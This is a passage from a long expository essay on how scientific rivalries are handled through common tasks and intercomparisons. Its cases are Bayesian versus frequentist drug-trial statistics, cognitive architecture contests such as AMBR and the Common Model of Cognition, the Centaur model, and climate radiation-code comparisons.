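Statisticians still disagreed about what should replace the threshold. In 2019 an editorial in one of the ASA's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The ASA's president set up a task force, partly because readers might mistake the editorial for official policy. The task force's 2021 statement called p-values and significance tests important tools that "should not be abandoned" (quoted in Statistical Modeling's *Thoughts on “The American Statistical Association President’s Task Force Statement”*, 2021). Matthews (2026), who had found no obvious effect on practice a year after the 2016 statement, thought the 2016 statement had said too much about what researchers shouldn't do and too little about what they should.

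### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators must approve or reject a drug even when statisticians disagree about the evidence. International guidelines have permitted Bayesian methods since 1998, but Alston & Bird (2026) report that large late-stage trials have rarely used them. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods to reach a trial's main conclusion.

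The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes trials that succeed if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds a threshold. A company can set the threshold so that an ineffective drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual frequentist limit. If the FDA agrees, the company can instead interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability of none. The prior must then reflect the earlier evidence accurately. One precedent is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022. Its main analysis combined data from the late-stage trial with data from an earlier one.

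In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Harrell distinguishes the chance that an ineffective treatment gives a positive result from the chance that a treatment with a positive result is ineffective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't. It will pass 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass will be useless, even though the frequentist error rate is only 2.5%.

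Bayesian designs can also make it easier to stop a trial early. Sokolova and colleagues describe a breast cancer trial, CALGB 49907, that stopped enrolling at 633 patients instead of 1,800. But in their simulations, the design that enrolled the fewest patients was substantially more likely to miss an effective drug.

The FDA's draft leaves much to negotiate. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that a biotechnology trade group asked the agency to specify when it would expect companies to meet the frequentist limit. European regulators are further from an answer. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the EMA calls frequentist methods the traditional standard, asks how to assess error control without them, and schedules a final paper for June 2028. Oke (2026) argues in *Dangers of Bayesian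 analyses and how to address them* that Bayesian analyses should supplement conventional ones, not replace them, because a biased prior can distort the result.

### Coexistence

In 2011 the American statistician Robert Kass proposed statistical pragmatism, a philosophy to match what many statisticians were already doing. Kass argued that confidence intervals and posteriors are both statements about a model, and apply to the world only as far as the model does. Frequentists and Bayesians therefore have to check the same assumptions. Hennig gave a similar explanation for the agreement among van Dongen's teams, who were all sceptical of their own models. Lakens thought that switching a whole department from one school of statistics to the other would make almost no difference to its work, but that teaching people to use statistics more thoughtfully would help a lot.

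Pragmatism works less well when the model is fine but the methods give different answers, as with the flour bags. A pragmatist can report both numbers, but someone still has to decide whether to adjust the machine.

The dispute has therefore ended in coexistence. Statisticians of both schools now use many of the same models and simulation methods, and largely agree on how people misuse p-values. They still disagree about whether a hypothesis can have a probability, whether the plan for when to stop collecting data affects the evidence, and who should choose the prior. Lab Manager's *Calling Time on 'Statistical Significance' in Science Research* quotes the 2019 editorial as acknowledging that statisticians had not agreed on a simple paradigm and might never do so. These disagreements cause fairly little practical trouble, since one person can run both kinds of analysis on the same data in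 an afternoon.

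## Giving rival cognitive architectures the same task

Trying out a rival theory of the whole mind can take years. One team worked from October 1998 to January 2001 on a single computer model of a person doing a simplified air traffic control job. Given how much effort each model took, it isn't surprising that most builders of cognitive architectures stuck to their own architecture and to tasks they had picked.

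### Newell's complaint

In 1973 the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell commented on the papers at a psychology symposium, under the title "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win". Newell thought well of the individual papers but could not see what they added up to. Psychologists would discover an effect and turn it into a question with two possible answers. Do people search their memory one item at a time, or all at once? Do they forget because memories fade, or because newer ones get in the way? Experiments would show that the answer was more complicated, and psychologists would move on to another effect.

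Biologists in the 1940s and 1950s did well with questions of this kind. Once Meselson and Stahl showed how DNA copies itself, other biologists could rely on the answer and ask something new. A psychologist's finding that people search their memory one item at a time is less secure, because the same people may search differently when given a longer list or different instructions.

As Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2010) recount in *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI*, Newell wanted psychologists to build what became known as cognitive architectures, and to use the same one for every task. Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, treats thinking as problem solving. When it can't tell what to do next, it treats that as a new problem and stores the solution as a rule. ACT-R, developed chiefly by the psychologist John Anderson, keeps facts separate from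 rules for action. Each fact has a level of activation that rises with use and fades with time, and the higher the activation, the faster and more reliably the model recalls the fact. EPIC simulates the eyes and hands in detail, mainly to predict how well people do two things at once.

Newell also listed what a theory of the mind would have to explain, and in 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned the list into 12 criteria called the Newell Test. For example, a theory should explain how people learn, use language and respond as fast as they do, through processes that a brain could carry out. The criteria are meant to catch theories that fit one experiment but fail elsewhere. A theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people forget from a list, but imply that they have too little memory to follow a story.

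Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting its connections. Each theory got one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". ACT-R did best on speed and badly on language and fit to the brain. Connectionism did badly on speed but well on the other two. Neither could explain how the mind might have evolved.

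These are modest marks for people grading their own theory, but they don't show which theory is ahead. A researcher who cares most about the brain will prefer connectionism, and one who cares about reaction times will prefer ACT-R, much as Kuhn would have expected. Some of the criteria are also hard to grade, since it is much less clear how to check whether a model has a sense of self than whether it answers as quickly as people do on a given task. The test also did not require the two theories to do the same task.

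### Four models of an air traffic controller

By then another project, the Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation project (AMBR), funded mostly by the US Air Force, had already set a common task. In *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, Gluck, Pew and Young (2005) count at least 24 architectures in recent reviews and describe two earlier attempts to compare models. A US Navy programme in the 1990s planned to compare several models of learning thoroughly, but lost its funding before it could. In a 1999 book on working memory, all the contributors answered the same questions about their models, but each applied their model to a different task.

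The research company BBN Technologies moderated AMBR. It designed the experiments, supplied the simulator and collected data from people. Four teams then built models to do the same task in that simulator. Afterwards, a panel of experts met with everyone involved to compare the models.

In the simulator, the controller is in charge of a square of airspace with an automated controller on each side. Before an aircraft crosses the border, the controller must accept it from a neighbour or hand it over by clicking buttons in the right order. Aircraft never collide, but one that reaches the border before this is done turns red and has to wait. *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints* (Rosbe, Chong and Kieras, 2001) lists the penalties: 50 points for each aircraft that turns red, another 10 for every minute it stays red, and 10 for each unnecessary click. Pilots may also ask to fly faster,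 and the controller must refuse if the aircraft is directly behind another going the same way. The penalty for a wrong answer is 50 points.

Marshall and Bartels (2005) summarise the first round in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*. Sixteen people did the task at three levels of difficulty and with two displays. One display gave all its information as text, and the other also coloured the aircraft that needed attention. With text alone people were slower, made more mistakes and felt they were working harder, especially when there was a lot to do.

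The four entrants were ACT-R; a combination of EPIC and Soar; COGNET/iGEN, a commercial system; and DCOG, an Air Force design without a central controller. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four came close to the trends and averages in the human data.

I find this less impressive than it sounds, because anyone could have guessed that people do worse when they are busier and have no colours to help them. The rival schemes of DNA copying predicted different bands in the centrifuge, but the four architectures agreed about which conditions would be harder, so the human data could only distinguish them by how closely they matched each measure. Some models did match particular measures better than others, but that is weak evidence about how the mind works.

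The expert panel also worried that people might have forgotten the most stressful parts of a session by the time they rated their workload on a questionnaire at the end. Another worry was that nobody had recorded where people were looking, so a model could get the right score with a strategy that no person used.

Marshall and Bartels later repeated the experiment with 16 people and an eye tracker. People scanned the screen differently depending on the display and how busy they were. The researchers also compared three measures of workload: the questionnaire, ACT-R's prediction and an index based on changes in pupil size. The three seemed to reflect different aspects of workload, so a model that matched people on one might not match them on another.

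### Holding back part of the data

In the second round, the teams mostly worked on converting the simulator and their models to a military standard so that other researchers could use them. TTCP's *Human Performance Modeling in Military Simulation* (2004), a report from a defence research partnership, says that with few exceptions the models behaved much as before.

For the next round, BBN added a learning task. Pilots now asked to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from feedback which requests to grant. According to Gluck and Pew's *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, the right answer depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each of which had two values, making eight kinds of request.

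In the easiest version, one property decided everything, so a controller might only need to look at the turbulence. In a harder version, one property decided most cases, but not all. In the hardest version, changing any one property reversed the answer, so knowing only the turbulence, or only the turbulence and the fuel, was no help. BBN combined each version with three workloads, in which the controller also had to hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft. Ten people did each of the nine conditions, for 90 in all, and everyone worked through eight ten-minute scenarios.

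BBN gave the teams the human learning data while they were still building their models, and it expected the models to fit those data fairly well. A transfer test was more demanding. As in the common task framework, the teams did not get the human results for this test in advance.

### The water tank

The Dynamic Stocks and Flows challenge of 2009 went further and judged models only on conditions their builders had not seen. Lebiere and colleagues, who organised it, chose a task that looks almost trivial. A person tries to keep the water in a tank at a target level for 100 turns. On each turn, they decide how much water to add or remove, the environment adds some of its own, and they see the new level.

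People find such problems surprisingly hard. In an earlier experiment, researchers showed graduate students at an elite university a graph of the flows into and out of a stock, and fewer than half could correctly sketch how the stock would change.

The organisers gave entrants data from people whose tanks had an inflow that gradually rose or fell. While the entrants worked on their models, the organisers tested 120 other people in five new conditions, with a target of six gallons. In three of these, the inflow followed a repeating pattern: 1, 5, 1, 5; the same pattern with one gallon randomly added or subtracted; and 0, 4, 2, 6. In the other two, the inflow rose steadily, but people's decisions took effect two or three turns late. Such delays make it easy to overcorrect, as when someone keeps turning the tap of a slow shower because the water is still cold, and then gets scalded. With the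 three-turn delay, a couple of people were at times about 40 million gallons off target.

The organisers compared each of the nine submitted models with individual people, using two measures. The root mean square error (RMSE) is roughly the typical distance between the model's results and the person's, with large misses counting extra. R² is the square of the correlation between them. It runs from zero to one and is high when the two sets of results have a nearly linear relation, even if their values are far apart.

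These measures can give completely different results. Suppose a person's tank alternates between 4 and 8 gallons. One model also alternates between 4 and 8 but is a turn out of step, so it has 8 when the person has 4. Another model stays at 6. The RMSE is 4 for the alternating model and 2 for the constant one, so the constant model scores better. R² is a perfect 1 for the alternating model, because squaring its correlation of −1 removes the minus sign, and it can't be calculated for the constant model.

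With two measures and five conditions, each model had ten ranks. The organisers added these up, and the lowest total won. The top four would have come in a different order on either measure alone:

| Overall place | Sum of RMSE ranks | Sum of R² ranks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Second | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| Third | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Fourth | 19 | 22 | 41 |

The model in third place had the best RMSE ranks of the nine, and it would have won if the organisers had left out R². Only one rank separated second from third and third from fourth, so a tiny change in one condition could have changed who was invited to present at that year's cognitive modelling conference.

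The ranks also don't show how bad the fits were. No model in any condition accounted for even 5% of the variation in what people did (every R² was below 0.05). With a delay of two turns, the four best models had RMSEs between 25,559.7 and 25,560.8 gallons, on a task with a target of six, so only about one gallon separated first place from fourth. Probably a few people had lost control of their tanks, and their runs accounted for nearly all of the error. Another model had the best R² of the nine in that condition, at 0.007, but its RMSE was about 10³⁷ gallons.

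One difficulty was that people differed a lot, and no model could match all of them turn by turn. When the organisers took the median across runs, the leading models looked broadly similar to people on the simple 1, 5 pattern.

### Three measures, three best models

Lebiere and colleagues then tried to separate two abilities in the noisy pattern. They measured control by how closely people's actions followed the correction the tank needed at that moment, and prediction by whether the rest of the action anticipated the water about to arrive. Both measures are correlations, and most people scored between 0.45 and 0.85 on control but only between 0 and 0.4 on prediction.

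The contest's winner, by Reitter, scored over 0.9 on control and well below zero on prediction. It corrected only the current error. Since the inflow alternated between high and low, the model was always one step behind and removed extra water just before a small inflow. The model by Iglesias and co-authors scored about 0.7 on control and 0.1 on prediction, which was closest to the average person. But it did the same thing on every run, while people's behavior varies.

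The organisers also compared the first 25 turns with the last 25. Most people got better at control, but about as many got worse at prediction as improved. A third model, by Halbruegge, came closest to this pattern, and its runs also varied more than those of the other two.

Reitter's model was best by the contest's measure, Iglesias's by resemblance to the average person, and Halbruegge's by learning and variety. Lebiere and colleagues concluded that it was hard to name a best model overall, and that comparisons should aim to understand the models in depth rather than declare a "winner".

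That seems right for this contest, but the organisers might have avoided some of the difficulty by choosing the measures earlier. Entrants knew they had to reproduce human behaviour, including its mistakes and limitations, but not whether matching the average person mattered more than matching the differences between people. Adding some randomness to a model isn't hard, and Iglesias's team might have done so if they had known variety would count.

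Even so, choosing the measure earlier would not have made the right choice obvious. An engineer who wants a simulated opponent for training pilots may care mostly about variety, since trainees soon learn to beat an opponent that always does the same thing. A psychologist studying how people learn will care more about what changes between the first turns and the last.

### Why a good fit proves little

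Even if one of these models had fitted perfectly, its architecture might have contributed little to the fit, because a model also contains knowledge about the particular task and settings that the modeller can adjust.

A model with enough free settings, such as how quickly a memory fades and how much random noise affects a choice, can come close to the human averages even if its account of the mind is wrong. A curve with six adjustable numbers can pass through any six points, and the first AMBR round had only six combinations of display and difficulty. The teams had less freedom than this comparison suggests, because they had to match several measures in each combination and an architecture fixes many of its settings.

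The task knowledge is harder to constrain. Someone has to write the rules for air traffic control, such as where to look and which aircraft to deal with first, because the architecture doesn't include them. Rosbe and colleagues, who built the EPIC-Soar model, wanted to base everything on established psychology, but they acknowledged that where no data or prominent theory existed, a modeller had to collect new data, extrapolate from related theories, or fall back on observation, introspection, intuition or a best guess. Two modellers could guess differently and produce quite different simulated controllers from the same architecture.

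In *Distributed Cognition (DCOG)*, Eggleston and McCreight (2006) complain that the leading architectures need a great deal of handcrafting for each new use, and that without it the models become brittle in unfamiliar situations. They had a reason to stress this, since they were promoting DCOG as an alternative, but their complaint fits what the EPIC-Soar team said about its own work.

This makes failures as hard to interpret as successes. If a Soar model does badly, a supporter of Soar can blame the rules the modeller wrote, and may well be right. Duhem's physicists could also blame an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory, but modellers can do so more easily because everybody knows that some of the rules were guesses.

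Fitting a model after seeing the data makes these problems worse. If the first version is too fast, the modeller can slow down its eye movements or have it check the screen more often, and try again. The final fit then depends partly on how long the modeller kept adjusting. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) still reports substantial debate about whether psychological theories generalise and whether anything constrains them enough.

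### What the modellers got out of it

People who organise such comparisons reasonably reply that hidden conditions take away some of this freedom. The entrants in the water tank challenge could not adjust their models to the delays, because they did not know there would be any. The new conditions used the same tank and controls, so the organisers could run each model unchanged. When a model ended up with more water than would fill the Sun, its builders learned something they could not have learned from a good fit to the original data.

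The common task also forced teams to work on things they had neglected. Gluck and Young report that the first AMBR round led each team to extend its architecture or test it in a new way, and that all four models ended up with some version of eyes and hands. The category-learning round pushed teams to add category learning to architectures that had lacked it. The EPIC-Soar team joined an existing Soar model of human concept learning to the air traffic model from the earlier round. Reusing parts like this is close to what Newell had wanted. It also leaves modellers less room for adjustment, since changing the learning component to suit air traffic control may spoil its fit to the older experiments.

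I think this reply justifies holding comparisons, but it doesn't help anyone choose between architectures. The teams came away with better models and a list of weaknesses, but none had a strong reason to give up its architecture for a rival's.

Lebiere and colleagues also underestimated how hard it would be to communicate. They struggled to tell entrants what they expected, and some entrants struggled to explain how their models worked. Researchers from different disciplines often used the same terms, but this tended to confuse the discussion. A later project, the Common Model of Cognition, started from what the architectures had in common.

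## Writing down what the architectures agree on

In 2013 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on integrated cognition, the study of how the parts of a mind work together. In the closing session a speaker summarised what the field believed, and the researchers in the room agreed. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*, this startled them, because competing groups had differed starkly in the past.

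John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom then tried to write the agreement down. Their 2017 article drew on the architectures they knew best: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, which Rosenbloom had developed. They named the result the Standard Model of the Mind, after the Standard Model of particle physics. At a second AAAI symposium that year, other scientists commented on the draft, and its proponents renamed it the Common Model of Cognition.

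### Five parts and a fast cycle

The Common Model has a working memory, which holds the person's current situation and goals, and two long-term memories. Declarative memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores skills as rules. Perception and motor modules connect these memories to the outside world.

Suppose someone is making tea and the kettle has just boiled. Perception adds this fact to working memory. A rule in procedural memory matches the situation and starts a search of declarative memory for the location of the teabags. The result appears in working memory, where it triggers another rule, which makes the motor module open the left-hand cupboard.

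In people, each of these cycles takes about 50 milliseconds. The modules can work at the same time, but procedural memory selects only one action per cycle. Planning and other complex activities consist of many cycles in a row, and the model has no special planning module. The memories contain symbols with numbers attached, which represent things like how recently the person used a fact. Learning happens gradually as a side effect of doing things. The full model has 16 such assumptions.

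Some theories of the mind contradict the Common Model's assumptions, so those assumptions are not trivial. But nobody can run the model on a computer, because it doesn't specify the mechanisms inside each part.

### Leaving out what people dispute

The Common Model includes only what its community agrees a humanlike mind must have. Researchers often leave something out because they have not yet agreed on it, not because they think it unimportant.

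Emotion is missing from the Common Model for this reason. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) describes an online workshop in June 2022 that produced a rough diagram in its final session. Four researchers refined the diagram and emailed the attendees twice for their views, the second time with a questionnaire. Even the attendees did not reach a consensus, so the four researchers and two of the attendees published the refined version only as a proposal.

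Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, is at a similar stage. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chess player who has run out of memorised opening moves. When no rule picks a move, Soar and Sigma automatically create a "substate", a temporary workspace for trying out moves on an imaginary board. ACT-R has no such mechanism, so its modellers need their own convention for labelling imagined positions. Soar also has a separate memory for past episodes, while ACT-R and Sigma store them with other facts.

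With the agreements and differences written down, a newcomer can learn what the architectures share without first studying three manuals, and a researcher looking for a discriminating experiment can start with substates or episodic memory. But the agreement itself adds no evidence. If three groups all assume a 50-millisecond cycle because they learned it from the same teacher, writing the number down does not make it more likely to be right. Agreement recorded in a consensus document on AI safety likewise adds no evidence by itself.

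### Can three architectures speak for dozens?

The three architectures are also related. Rosenbloom helped create Soar before developing Sigma, so their similarities are weaker evidence than if strangers had arrived at them separately.

Gluck, Pew and Young counted at least 24 architectures, and some fit the Common Model poorly. DCOG, an AMBR entrant, had no central controller, which is hard to reconcile with the model's cycle, in which procedural memory picks every action. Clarion and MIDCA handle metacognition with extra modules that monitor ordinary thinking, whereas Laird and colleagues want the same modules to handle both.

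The Common Model is best understood as the consensus of one large family of architectures. Its proponents can reply that the 2013 symposium drew on a much wider group, including roboticists, but people who doubt that the mind works with symbols and rules were probably less likely to attend.

### Bello and Bringsjord's objections

Bello and Bringsjord thought, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, that even Soar and ACT-R agreed less than they seemed to. They noted that the model left out consciousness, although few facts about human minds are more certain than that they are conscious.

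If conscious thoughts are simply whatever is in working memory, a person modelled in Soar would be conscious of far more at any moment than the same person modelled in ACT-R. Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, while ACT-R allows only one item in each of its working memory's buffers. Laird had suggested to Bello that conscious deliberation might instead be what happens in Soar's substates, but ACT-R has no substates.

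Bello and Bringsjord also expected the proponents to say that consciousness was missing from the model because nobody agreed about it. They called this a double standard, since working memory is central to the model and psychologists disagree about that too. They have a point, although disagreement about consciousness goes deeper.

In *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer, though not as a reply to Bello and Bringsjord. They match four theories of consciousness to parts of the model. On their account, people can report what is in working memory, and the felt quality of experience might come from feedback within the modules or from complex representations. This mapping gives consciousness a possible place in the model but doesn't settle how much working memory can hold.

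Bello and Bringsjord also objected that similar diagrams do not prove convergence, and they wanted a theorem instead. Researchers would take a fact that every ten-year-old learns, such as that any number multiplied by 1 is itself, write it in each architecture's notation, and prove that the three versions are equivalent. The later proposals on emotion and metacognition still rely on words and diagrams.

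The theorem would not show much, because two programming languages can both express this fact without resembling each other as theories of the mind. But the complaint behind it is fair, because anyone can find some similarity between two diagrams, and the proponents had no agreed standard for how much similarity was enough.

### Testing the model on brain scans

The diagram did make one kind of test possible, because it shows which parts of the mind communicate directly. In *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018) assigned each part to a brain region. Working memory, for instance, was assigned to the prefrontal cortex, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

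They then used dynamic causal modelling, in which the researcher draws a network of regions and assumes that activity in one region changes activity in the regions it connects to. A computer predicts the scanner signal from each region and adjusts the strength of the connections until the predictions fit the recordings as closely as possible. The researcher repeats this with other wirings and compares the fits, with a penalty for complexity. In scans of 103 people doing four tasks, the Common Model beat two rival networks on every task.

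Stocco and a larger team published a bigger test in 2021, using brain scans of healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes the method. The test used six sets of task recordings, covering abilities such as working memory, recognising emotions, decision-making, language, arithmetic and understanding other people. The team compared the Common Model with six rival networks made of the same five regions. In three of the rivals, all communication went through one central region, either working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory. In the other three, signals moved in stages from perception to action, with procedural memory at a different stage in each. The team estimated how likely each network was to be the best fit for any given person, and the Common Model had the highest probability.

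Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model and also co-wrote the 2021 study that tested it. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the choice of rivals matters a great deal because the method can only rank the networks it is given. One of the six was nearly the same as the Common Model. It also had working memory at the centre, and lacked only a direct link between perception and action.

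All seven networks had the same five parts, so the test could not show that these are the right parts. It also could not help anyone choose between ACT-R and Soar, which share the diagram. It provides little evidence about the 50-millisecond cycle, because the scanner took one image every 720 milliseconds, or about one every 14 cycles.

Sibert and colleagues extended the test to 168 people who were lying in the scanner without a task, and the Common Model again fitted best. By one calculation, the odds favoured it over every rival by more than 10²⁵⁰ to one. When they allowed different networks to be best for different people, as the 2021 study had, there was a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the best fit for more people than any rival. The second figure is still high, but the difference between the two shows how much the apparent certainty depends on the statistical assumptions.

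The mapping from diagram to brain has also changed. In the best-performing network in 2018, procedural memory regulated communication between other regions, and a version with an ordinary direct link instead did worse. The resting study used only direct links.

Steffen and Sibert, in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, raised a more serious problem in 2025. They repeated the comparison on 100 people doing the social task, and the Common Model won as before. Then they checked whether it predicted each region's signal better than a flat line at the average would have:

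| Region for | People (of 100) whose signal the model predicted better than a flat line |
|---|---|
| Perception | 94 |
| Working memory | 54 |
| Motor control | 45 |
| Procedural memory | 9 |
| Long-term memory | 5 |

Only two people passed in all five regions. The rival networks did about equally badly, so the result doesn't favour any of them. But if the signals from two of the five regions are mostly unpredictable, it is hard to be confident about how those regions connect to the rest. The Common Model also had slightly more connections than its rivals, and Steffen and Sibert suggest comparing it with randomly wired networks of the same complexity. They don't think their findings invalidate the earlier results. Sibert helped produce those results, which makes the criticism more persuasive.

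### Centaur

By then psychologists were also considering a very different kind of model as a rival to the architectures. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama language model trained further on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all described in words. The training took about five days on a single processor.

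Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. It beat specialist psychological models in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to a person's actual choice, compared with 57% for the specialist models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did well on some new problems. For example, after training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it could predict what people did when the same game was about magic carpets.

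This is close to the common task framework, but each specialist model covered one kind of task, so the contest did not show how ACT-R or Soar would have performed.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Lebiere and Stocco are among the co-authors, as is Gluck, who had worked on AMBR. They argue that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including one in which people remember long lists better than short ones. No serious theory of memory allows that pattern, so finding it would count against a theory like ACT-R but not against Centaur. They also point out that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so people and Centaur have not done quite the same task.

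The two sides even disagree about how well Centaur meets the Newell Test. Binz and colleagues said that Centaur was the first model to meet most of the test's 12 criteria. Orr and colleagues replied that Centaur stops learning once its training ends, and that its speed depends on the computer it runs on. Binz and colleagues found that people took longer over choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain, but this doesn't explain what people were doing while they chose.

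Other critics doubt the predictions themselves. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a January 2026 study suggesting that Centaur had mostly memorised patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out more generally that two systems can give the same answers by different processes, as a calculator and a child do when they add.

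Some of this depends on what people want from Centaur. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of human participants to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has sped up a lot of research in chemistry. Someone who wants to test an experiment before recruiting people may not care how the simulator works, as long as it is accurate.

### Resolved or overtaken?

Builders of several architectures now accept a common outline, which partly resolved the old rivalry. But no experiment persuaded ACT-R's users to adopt Soar, or the reverse. *Proceedings of ICCM 2025* (Hough and Sibert, 2025) collects papers that still use ACT-R, Clarion and CHREST, an architecture built around how people group information into chunks. In some, researchers have added language models to an architecture, for example to supply it with rules. The Common Model makes it easier for these groups to coexist by giving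 them a shared vocabulary.

The argument has also moved on to whether a theory of the mind needs mechanisms at all. Orr and colleagues mention both Soar and ACT-R as mature examples of what Centaur lacks, and the differences between the two hardly matter to their case. Their disagreement with Binz and colleagues resembles the one between Cox and Breiman over whether prediction should be the main test of a statistical model. A higher score on Psych-101 would not settle the disagreement over Centaur, because Orr and colleagues already accept that it predicts well.

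## Running rival climate models under the same conditions

Unlike Soar and ACT-R, which rest on different ideas about how a mind works, rival climate models share most of their physics. Their builders disagree mainly about clouds and other small-scale processes.

### What the models calculate

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, typically about a hundred kilometres across and stacked in layers. Each box has a temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. A computer uses the laws of physics to calculate these values some minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it has simulated decades or centuries of weather.

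Many clouds are only about a kilometre wide, smaller than the grid boxes of a climate model. Modellers have to estimate the clouds' effect from the average conditions in each box, using rules called parameterisations. One such rule might give the cloud cover at a certain humidity. Most parameterisations contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as how fast ice crystals fall, and two careful groups can write different rules for the same cloud.

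Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. At first, doubling it reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.9 watts per square metre (W/m²), which modellers write as F. The planet then warms until it loses that much more heat. If each degree of warming lets an extra λ W/m² escape, the sensitivity is F/λ:

| λ (W/m² per °C) | Climate sensitivity, 3.9/λ (°C) |
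|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 |

The first row shows roughly what would happen if the Earth warmed and nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. These feedbacks lower λ. Clouds can raise or lower it.

A small error in λ changes a model's sensitivity more when λ is too low than when it is too high. If the true value is 1.3, a model with a value of 0.9 has a sensitivity 1.3 °C too high, while a model with 1.7 has a sensitivity only 0.7 °C too low. This is one reason scientists have found it hard to rule out a very high sensitivity.

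### Starting with a cloudless sky

In 1982 a project sponsored by the US Department of Energy began comparing radiation codes, the parts of climate models that calculate how sunlight and heat pass through the air. Physicists know fairly well how gases absorb radiation, so this looked like the easy part, at least without clouds. The organisers gave every group the same temperatures and gases for each column of air and asked them to calculate how much infrared radiation would flow up and down.

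*The Intercomparison of Radiation Codes Used in Climate Models* (Ellingson, Ellis and Fels, 1991) reports that 38 groups submitted 41 sets of results for 55 cloudless cases, though few groups completed them all. The early comparisons showed differences of 30 to 70 W/m², according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues). Doubling carbon dioxide changes the flow of radiation by only about 4 W/m². Much, but not all, of an error cancels when a modeller subtracts one run from another. Ellingson and colleagues found that the codes still differed by 30–40% on the effect of changing a gas such as carbon dioxide.

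Some of the differences arose because several codes contained programming mistakes or used outdated data. The organisers gave the groups about a year to revise their results. More of the codes then came close to the most detailed calculations, which separately treat each of the many thousands of wavelengths that gases absorb. These "line-by-line" calculations are far too slow for a climate model, but they agreed with one another to within 1%.

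Ellingson and colleagues warned that the agreement among the line-by-line calculations might partly reflect "a common set of unverified assumptions". For example, two of the leading codes used the same formula for a poorly understood part of water vapour's absorption. When another group used a different formula, the cooling of the air it calculated changed a lot at some heights. Nobody had good enough measurements from within the atmosphere to show which formula was right.

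The modellers therefore asked for measurements. One of them, Warren Wiscombe, recalls in Earthzine that frustrated colleagues asked him and Robert Ellingson, "Why don't you guys develop a field campaign?" They did, and the idea grew into a permanent programme of observing stations, the ARM Program, which installed its first instruments on the plains of the central United States in spring 1992.

These measurements did much to settle the question. In *Contributions of the ARM Program to Radiative Transfer Modeling*, Mlawer, Iacono and colleagues describe how researchers checked a line-by-line code against the new data and then built a fast code that imitated it. In tests on 42 cloudless columns of air, the fast code's infrared results were mostly within 1.5 W/m² of the line-by-line calculation. Weather and climate centres in Europe and the United States adopted the fast code. ARM's observations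 also provided better test cases for later comparisons. *The Continual Intercomparison of Radiation Codes* (2012) used them, so a group could compare its code with measurements of a real sky and not only with other codes.

Modellers could resolve this dispute because they could run the radiation code outside the model and because the underlying physics was well known. They can't isolate the cloud code in this way, and the physics of clouds is not well known.

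### Tracing the differences to clouds

Later in the 1980s, a project called FANGIO compared whole models of the atmosphere. The organisers prescribed a change in sea temperature, because raising the carbon dioxide and waiting for a simulated ocean to warm would have taken too much computing. Each group then calculated how much more or less heat escaped to space. Dividing the change in escaping heat by the change in temperature gives λ.

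Robert Cess and co-authors compared 19 models in *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes* (1990) and found that sensitivity varied roughly threefold. To find out why, they compared the heat that would have escaped if the same air had contained no clouds. The models differed much less on that measure, so most of the variation had to come from cloud feedback, the effect of changes in clouds on further warming.

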